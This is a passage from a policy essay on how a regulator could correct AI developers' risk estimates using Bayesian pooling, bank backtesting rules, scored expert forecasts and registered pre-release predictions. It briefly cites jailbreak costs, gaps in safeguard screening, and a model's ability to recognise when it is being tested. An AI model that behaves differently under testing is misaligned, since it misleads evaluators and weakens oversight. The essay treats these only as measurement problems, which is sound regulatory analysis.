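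It may be easier to work backwards from the decision. Suppose the regulator will tolerate a risk of 1 in 1,000. With the original prior, the corrected risk exceeds that level once *w* passes 0.19. The regulator and the developer then only have to agree on whether twelve academic failures together count for more or less than about two and a quarter failures of safeguards like the developer's.

### Developers with short records

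The regulator may also have a few resolved claims from the developer itself. A correction based only on two or three cases would rest on very little evidence, but giving all developers the same correction would be unfair to the careful ones. Partial pooling is a compromise that moves each developer's estimated failure rate towards the group's average, and moves it further if the developer has few cases.

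*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) sets out a model of this kind for AI test questions that come in groups. Each group has its own success rate, drawn from a Beta distribution that all the groups share. Applied to developers, with an average failure rate *g* and a strength *s*, it gives a developer with *f* failures in *n* claims an estimated rate of

(*sg* + *f*) / (*s* + *n*)

This is the earlier formula with the group's average as the prior. The strength *s* is higher when developers are more alike. The table uses an average of 20% and a strength of 10.

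| Developer | Failures | Own failure rate | Rate after pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 in 2 claims | 50% | 25% |
| B | 20 in 40 claims | 50% | 44% |
| C | No resolved claims | Unknown | 20% |

A and B have the same failure rate, but B has enough cases for the regulator to believe it.

Pooling can change conclusions as well as numbers. When *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) analysed nine sets of language model results separately, six showed no effect and three were undecided. After partial pooling, all nine showed no effect. Pooling is useful if the groups are alike, but it could hide a developer that is worse than the others and has few resolved claims.

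The strength *s* is hard to estimate because the regulator has to infer it from the differences between only a handful of developers. Developer A's pooled rate would be 35% with a strength of 2 and 21% with a strength of 50. On FAR.AI's leaderboard, the cost of a reliable jailbreak differed more than fortyfold between developers, which suggests a low strength.

Partial pooling also gives developers with bad records a reason to hide them. Developer C gets the average rate because it has published nothing that anyone could score. The regulator could remove this incentive by giving developers without a record a rate from the worse end of the group.

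A regulator should pool errors relative to what developers claimed, not raw failure rates. Suppose one developer claims that its safeguards fail 1% of the time when they fail 5% of the time, and another claims 10% when the true figure is 20%. The first developer has better safeguards, but its claimed rate has to be multiplied by five, while the second developer's only has to be doubled.

### Counting one mistake twice

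So far the example corrects only one factor. A regulator with several records will want to use all of them, and may then correct the same mistake more than once.

Suppose a record of safeguards raises the developer's claim by a factor of 12, and a record of outside reviews shows that developers' overall estimates have also been 12 times too low. Applying both corrections multiplies the claim by 144, to 1 in 69. But if the overall estimates were too low only because the safeguards failed more often than expected, both records contain the same error, and the claim should be multiplied by only 12. Anthropic's contractor gap, for example, could easily appear in both records, as a safeguard that wasn't running and as an omission from a risk report.

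The same thing can happen between factors. When a jailbroken model gives good advice on weapons, one scorer may record a failed safeguard and another an ability that the developer had missed. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) addresses a similar problem when it splits the risk of AI-assisted cyberattacks into steps. It leaves out any step that would fail for the same reason as an earlier one, and estimates the chance of success at each step given that the previous steps succeeded. By analogy, the regulator would score safeguards only on models that had the dangerous ability, and would assign each mistake to a single factor.

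Linked errors can also make the correction too small. Suppose half of all developers estimate everything correctly, and the other half understate both the capability factor and the safeguard factor ninefold. The average correction for each factor is then 5, and multiplying the two gives 25. But the second group's overall estimates are 81 times too low, so the average correction across all developers should be 41.

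Murray and colleagues preserve such links by taking all the factors in each round of a simulation from one expert's estimates instead of mixing several experts'. A regulator could do the same with past developers, applying all of one developer's errors together. This requires developers with known errors on several factors, which at present mostly means Anthropic. Where the regulator knows the shared cause, such as a model's ability to recognise tests, it can enter that cause into the calculation once and apply it to every factor that depends on it.

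Murray and colleagues' model still leaves out some links. They point out that more attackers would probably try if an attack were more likely to succeed, but they don't include this effect. In the example, if weaker safeguards attracted enough attackers to double the third factor to 0.2, the corrected risk at *w* = 0.25 would be about 1 in 400 instead of 1 in 810.

They also mention a "leak" term for routes to harm that the model doesn't include, but set it to zero for simplicity. If such routes added a risk of 1 in 2,000 a year, the total in the example would be about 1 in 580. Correcting the three factors would never reveal this part of the risk. Analysts missed the causes of some nuclear accidents in the same way.

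Caution can also accumulate if a regulator uses the upper 95% limit for every factor. Quigley and colleagues warn that combining such limits makes the result more pessimistic than the 5% level implies. If three factors each have a limit three times their best estimate, the product of the limits is 27 times the product of the best estimates. The NRC prefers to add caution only at the end, which avoids this problem.

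### Errors in the cautious direction

Some developers overestimate a risk, and these errors belong in the record too. Suppose three past estimates were too low, by factors of 10, 4 and 2, and two were too high, by factors of 2 and 4. Averaging the logarithms of all five errors gives a correction factor of 1.6. If the regulator counts only the three underestimates, the factor is 4.3.

Safeguards that held also affect the correction. If all 12 cases in the worked example had held instead of failing, the safeguard factor at *w* = 1 would fall from 0.02 to 0.009, and the claimed risk would fall by roughly half, to 1 in 22,000. The 12 failures instead multiply it by 28. Failures have a larger effect because someone who expects a 2% failure rate finds a failure much more surprising than a success, not because the method is biased against the developer. The successes may also deserve a lower weight,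 since testers might have given up too early.

A correction that could never lower a developer's risk estimate would discourage developers from being cautious, but lowering an estimate because of a good record on a proxy is dangerous if the proxy turns out to be irrelevant. A reasonable compromise would be to let good results offset bad ones from the start, but to keep the corrected estimate from falling below the developer's own figure until the record includes a substantial number of independent cases, perhaps the 14 that a cautious correction needs.

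Leaving out the overestimates to err on the high side isn't always safer, because a high estimate of one rate can lead to a low estimate of a risk calculated from it. Winkler and colleagues give the example of Casey, the newborn daughter of one of them, who was the first baby to test positive for a rare disorder after about 13,000 correct negative results. Using the rule of three, which gave a high upper limit for the false alarm rate, the chance that Casey was ill came out at only 1.8%. A realistic estimate of the false alarm rate gave 5.3%. An AI regulator who overestimated how often a monitor raises false alarms would likewise underestimate the chance that an alarm was real, and would be too slow to act on real alarms.

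## Building a record on purpose: scored forecasts, bank backtesting and test questions

None of the records described so far was made to correct anyone's estimates. AISI attacks safeguards to find weaknesses, and the White House asked companies for promises rather than forecasts. A regulator could instead require developers to make predictions that outsiders can check within months. Bank supervisors have required this of banks since the 1990s, and researchers who depend on expert opinion use test questions to check the experts.

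### How supervisors count a bank's bad days

Banks that trade shares and bonds must hold capital, money that can absorb their losses. Many large banks calculate the amount with their own models, and a model that understates the risk saves them money. The Basle Committee, an international group of bank supervisors, set out a test to discourage such understatement in its *Supervisory Framework for the Use of "Backtesting"* (1996).

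Every day, the bank states its value at risk, a loss that it should exceed on only one trading day in a hundred. When the actual loss is larger, the supervisor counts a breach. An accurate model should produce two or three breaches in 250 trading days, or about a year. To set the capital requirement, the supervisor multiplies the bank's own risk estimate by 3, or by more if there were at least five breaches. Newer rules in the Basel Committee's *Internal models approach* start the multiplier at 1.5 and apply it to a different measure of loss.

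| Breaches in 250 days | Zone | Multiplier, 1996 rules | Multiplier, newer rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | Green | 3.00 | 1.50 |
| 5 | Yellow | 3.40 | 1.70 |
| 6 | Yellow | 3.50 | 1.76 |
| 7 | Yellow | 3.65 | 1.83 |
| 8 | Yellow | 3.75 | 1.88 |
| 9 | Yellow | 3.85 | 1.92 |
| 10 or more | Red | 4.00 | 2.00 |

Under the 1996 rules, a bank with an estimate of $100 million needs $300 million of capital after four breaches, $340 million after five and $400 million after ten.

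These increases are based on the bank's own errors. Five breaches in 250 days mean the bank's limit held on 98% of days instead of the intended 99%. If daily results follow a normal distribution, the bank would have to multiply its limit by about 1.14 to reach 99%, and 3 × 1.14 is about 3.4.

The test often gives the wrong answer. An accurate model has a 10.8% chance of five or more breaches in a year. A model that breaches twice as often as it should has a 44% chance of staying in the green zone. The Basle Committee knew this, so in the yellow zone the increase is presumed, but a bank can avoid it by proving that its model is sound. In the red zone the increase is close to automatic, because an accurate model has only about 3 chances in 10,000 of reaching it.

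Even this test uses a proxy. The capital rules concern losses over ten days, but supervisors check one-day estimates because banks change their holdings too much in ten days for a fair comparison.

### Quiet years, then 2008 and 2020

In *An Evaluation of Bank VaR Measures for Market Risk* (2014), O'Brien and Szerszen studied the daily figures of five large American banks from the early 2000s through the financial crisis. Before June 2007 the banks had almost no breaches. Their limits were typically about twice as high as they needed to be, and they also counted fee income in their daily results, which made breaches rarer. During the crisis, three of the banks breached their limits on 2.7% to 4% of days, and the other two on 5% and 10%. These breaches came in clusters.

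UBS reported 16 breaches in 2007, its first since 1998, according to Risk.net's *VAR exceptions reflect volatile season*. An accurate limit would have produced about 20 breaches in the eight full years between. Supervisors should have concluded from UBS's clean record that its limits were too loose to test the model, but the Basel multiplier depends only on whether a bank has too many breaches.

The correction was also too small during the crisis. At the two worst banks that O'Brien and Szerszen studied, the average limit in that period was no more than 30% of the loss that the bank exceeded on 1% of days. Those limits needed to be more than three times as high, but breaches could raise the multiplier by at most one-third, from 3 to 4. The basic multiplier of 3, which applies whatever the bank's record, provided a much larger margin. Another Risk.net article, *Exceptions to the rule*, concludes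 that the crisis showed breach counts can't predict which banks will fail.

When markets crashed again in March 2020, regulators suspended part of the scheme. *Banks' Backtesting Exceptions during the COVID-19 Crash* (Abboud, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) reports that the nine most important American banks averaged 6.3 breaches each in the first quarter. The best of several simple models the researchers tested on a simple portfolio would have had six. Regulators attributed the breaches mainly to the market and excluded all those from 6 to 27 March. This spared banks about $3.3 billion in extra capital requirements when regulators wanted them to keep lending.

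An AI regulator will hear the same argument when a new kind of jailbreak gets past every developer's safeguards in the same month. It may be unfair to penalise one company for missing something that every developer missed, but the regulator should still use the failure to correct the risk estimates, because an error that all developers make at once is one of the more likely causes of a catastrophe.

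### Scoring experts on questions with known answers

The statistician Roger Cooke developed another method, the classical model, for questions that nobody can answer by measurement. Experts answer these questions along with test questions from their own field, whose answers the organisers know or will soon learn. In one American study of food poisoning, the organisers asked how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for salmonella in 2016 (the answer was 200).

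For each question, the expert gives three numbers: one that the true value has a 5% chance of falling below, a median, and one that it has a 95% chance of falling below. These divide the possible answers into four ranges. Over many questions, 5% of the true values should fall in the lowest range, 45% in each of the middle two and 5% in the highest. Cooke (2016), in *Supplementary Online Material for Cross Validation of Classical Model*, measures the departure from this pattern as

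2*N* × Σ *s* ln(*s*/*p*)

where *N* is the number of questions, *s* is the share of true values that fell in each range and *p* is the share that should have. The calibration score is the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would depart from the pattern at least this much. It runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

An expert could get a good calibration score by giving ranges so wide that they are useless, so Cooke also gives each expert an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges. An expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, but is zero if the calibration score is below a cut-off. Here is an invented example with ten questions and two experts, one of whom gives much narrower ranges.

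| | True values in the four ranges | Departure | Calibration | Information | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 0, 5, 4, 1 | 1.5 | 0.68 | 1 | 96% |
| Expert B | 2, 3, 2, 3 | 10.6 | 0.014 | 2 | 4% |

Expert B's ranges should have contained nine of the ten answers but contained only five. B gave twice as much information, but this hardly helps, because calibration scores differ between experts far more than information scores do. With a cut-off of 0.05, B would get no weight.

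Real experts often look like B. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) collected 49 studies with 530 experts, and about three-quarters of the experts scored below 0.05. Cooke and his colleagues also shuffled answers at random among the experts in each study to see whether luck could explain the differences. In 20 of the 49 studies, the real panel's average calibration was higher than in 95% of the shuffled versions. Luck alone would have produced two or three such studies.

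Cooke and colleagues calculated the weights from 80% of the test questions and checked them on the rest, to see whether they help on new questions. The weighted panel got a better combined score than a panel with equal weights in 42 of the 49 studies. The gain came from narrower ranges, since the weighted panel's calibration was slightly worse (0.43 against 0.54). For a single best guess, combining the experts' full ranges with equal weights, instead of averaging their medians, reduced the typical error by about a third. The performance weights then reduced it by roughly another tenth.

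Tests on older studies gave less clear results. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) reports that Clemen found the weights better in only 9 of 14 studies, while Lin and Cheng found a clear advantage across 28 studies but none across an expanded set of 40. Colson and Cooke argue that these tests, which left out one question at a time, were biased against the weights. They also acknowledge that researchers can rarely check a panel's answers to the questions it was convened to answer, so nearly all the evidence comes from test questions.

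A regulator could give developers' staff and outside reviewers the same test questions and use the method to decide whose estimates of catastrophic risk deserve more weight. Some screening seems worthwhile. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), one expert who was asked how much AI would add to a risk gave a figure three times lower than the baseline without AI, apparently because they overlooked the baseline. But the method doesn't correct the estimates upward. Colson and Cooke stress that it leaves each expert's answers unchanged and adjusts only their weight. If everyone on the panel is too optimistic about catastrophe, the weighted answer will be too.

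### Forecasts registered before each release

An AI version could combine the two methods. Before each major release, the developer would register numerical forecasts with the regulator. The regulator would date them and keep them sealed until the outcomes were known, then publish them. Sealing them would avoid telling attackers how long the developer expects its safeguards to last.

| Forecast | Who finds the answer | When |
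|---|---|---|
| Expert hours needed to find a universal jailbreak for biological weapons requests | Outside testers with a fixed budget | Within three months |
| Score on a named capability test, with stated tools and number of attempts | A second team of testers | Within three months |
| Number of incidents involving this model that the law requires the developer to report | The authority that receives the reports | After six months |
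| Share of the model's traffic that its classifiers didn't screen | An auditor | After six months |

For each quantity, the developer would give the same three numbers as Cooke's experts. Asking for quantities avoids much of the difficulty of scoring probabilities, because each outcome can be compared with its forecast as a ratio, just as a finished railway's cost can. If a developer's median forecast is 20 hours and testers need five, the forecast was too favourable by a factor of four. The regulator could rank these ratios and read off an uplift, as Flyvbjerg did.

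If five developers each make six major releases a year and register ten forecasts for each release, that gives 300 resolved forecasts a year, 60 from each developer. The 300 would include 30 forecasts of jailbreak times if each release has one.

Supervisors could then count breaches as they do for banks. If each forecast includes a limit, with a stated 10% chance that the outcome will be more dangerous than that limit, an accurate developer will have about six breaches in 60 forecasts. Under the Basel rule for setting zones, the yellow zone would start at ten breaches and the red zone at 16. An accurate developer would have a 7% chance of landing in yellow or red, compared with 79% for a developer whose limits are breached twice as often as stated. This test would therefore distinguish accurate from inaccurate forecasters better than the one for banks does.

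These figures assume that the forecasts are independent, but they won't be. If a developer misjudges one model badly, most of its ten forecasts for that release could fail together. Added to the usual five or so breaches from its other releases, those failures would put the developer in the yellow zone. If each developer's forecasts have a correlation of 0.3 with one another, the 300 forecasts have an effective sample size of only about 16.

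Developers may also become better forecasters, which would make their old errors a poor guide to correcting their new claims. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends scored tournaments on AI milestones 6 to 24 months away. It also describes an earlier experiment in which experts and superforecasters both badly underestimated progress on AI tests. By the second year, machine learning researchers' calibration had improved, but superforecasters were still underestimating progress. A regulator would welcome an improvement like the researchers', even though it would make the record go out of date sooner.

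A bigger problem is that calibration may not carry over to new kinds of model. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026), researchers trained small models and tried to predict when an ability would appear. They fixed their forecasting rule in advance, and the forecast ranges covered all ten runs of a configuration they hadn't tried before. But corrections fitted under one set of training conditions didn't work under others. The banks had a similar problem in 2007, because their models were fitted to data from calmer markets.

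Even a perfect score would provide little evidence about the third factor in the risk estimate, the chance that a catastrophe follows once a capable model's safeguards have failed. None of the four forecasts in the table covers it, and it is hard to think of a forecast that would cover it and resolve within months.

### What existing laws would supply

Some of the outcomes will soon come from reports required by law. California's SB 53 has required large developers to report serious safety incidents within 15 days since January 2026, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. From January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to report within 72 hours. Both states also require these developers to publish safety frameworks. In 2028, Illinois will become the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier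 developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

A regulator can use incident reports to check a developer's forecast, but the reports don't include the forecast itself, so a regulator that receives two in a year can't tell whether the developer expected none or ten. There will probably be few reports, and forecasts will have to specify which state's definition of an incident they use. The Illinois audits could be more useful if auditors also checked when the developer made its forecasts and whether it recorded the outcomes honestly, but that would depend on the scope of the audit.

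None of these laws seems to require a numerical estimate of catastrophic risk. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) find in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that SB 53 and the EU's AI Act largely leave the methods of risk assessment undefined. The EU's code for general-purpose AI comes closest to requiring a number, because it calls for developers of the most advanced models to estimate risks as well as model them. It specifies "state of the art" methods without defining them, and Jackson and colleagues see no consensus on what those are. A developer could plausibly satisfy this wording with a rating like "low". If European officials decided that the state of the art included registered forecasts, they might get numerical estimates without a new law.

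### How developers could game the score

A developer that writes its own questions will choose easy ones. It could forecast that testers will need at least one minute to jailbreak its model, or predict a "strong" result that nobody can score. The best remedy is for the regulator to ask every developer the same questions, specifying the tester, the budget and the version of the test. The regulator could also compare each forecast with a simple rule, such as assuming that the new model will do as well as the last one, and give credit only if the forecast is more accurate.

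But fixed questions soon go out of date. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) began as an attempt to forecast AI milestones and became an audit of the evidence. It finds that testing methods changed, new versions of tests didn't always keep the same scale, and many results came from a few sources. Developers can also train their models for questions they know in advance, so the regulator would need to keep some questions secret and replace others every year.

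Padding is harder to prevent. If the regulator penalises only forecasts that prove too favourable, a developer can predict terrible results for every model and never have a breach. American banks set their limits too high before 2007 even though this raised their capital requirements, and Abboud and colleagues explain that underestimating risk costs a bank more than overestimating it.

A regulator could score forecasts with a proper scoring rule, which gives forecasters their best expected score only if they state what they believe. The choice of rule matters when probabilities are small. Suppose a developer believes an incident has a 10% chance but says 1%. Under the common Brier rule, which squares the gap between forecast and outcome, its expected penalty rises by only 9%, from 0.090 to 0.098. Under a logarithmic rule, it rises by 44%, from 0.325 to 0.470. The regulator should also make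 the developer use the same forecasts in its risk report, so that overstating the probabilities raises the report's risk estimate too.

No scoring rule works if the developer cares more about something else, and avoiding a delayed release could easily matter more to it than avoiding a bad score. A developer can also score well with an unsafe model. If it correctly predicts that a jailbreak will take ten minutes, its forecast is perfect, but its safeguard is still useless. The regulator would therefore have to set safety requirements separately and use the score only to decide how far to trust the developer's numbers.

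The most damaging way for developers to respond to scoring would be to look less hard for problems. Developers find many of their own incidents, so one that searches its records thoroughly will have a worse score than one that doesn't. For jailbreak times and test scores, the regulator can choose the testers and fix their hours in advance. It can also copy a rule from the newer Basel standards, under which a day with missing figures counts as a breach. A developer that refused to give testers access would then be counted as having missed its forecast.

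Outside testers can't do this for incidents inside the company, because only the developer has the records. The regulator could require a minimum search, such as a random sample of transcripts that an auditor also reads, and impose a much larger penalty for an incident that someone else finds first. But a random sample will usually miss rare incidents. If 4 of 141,000 transcripts contain serious incidents, an auditor who reads 1,000 of them has about a 3% chance of seeing at least one.
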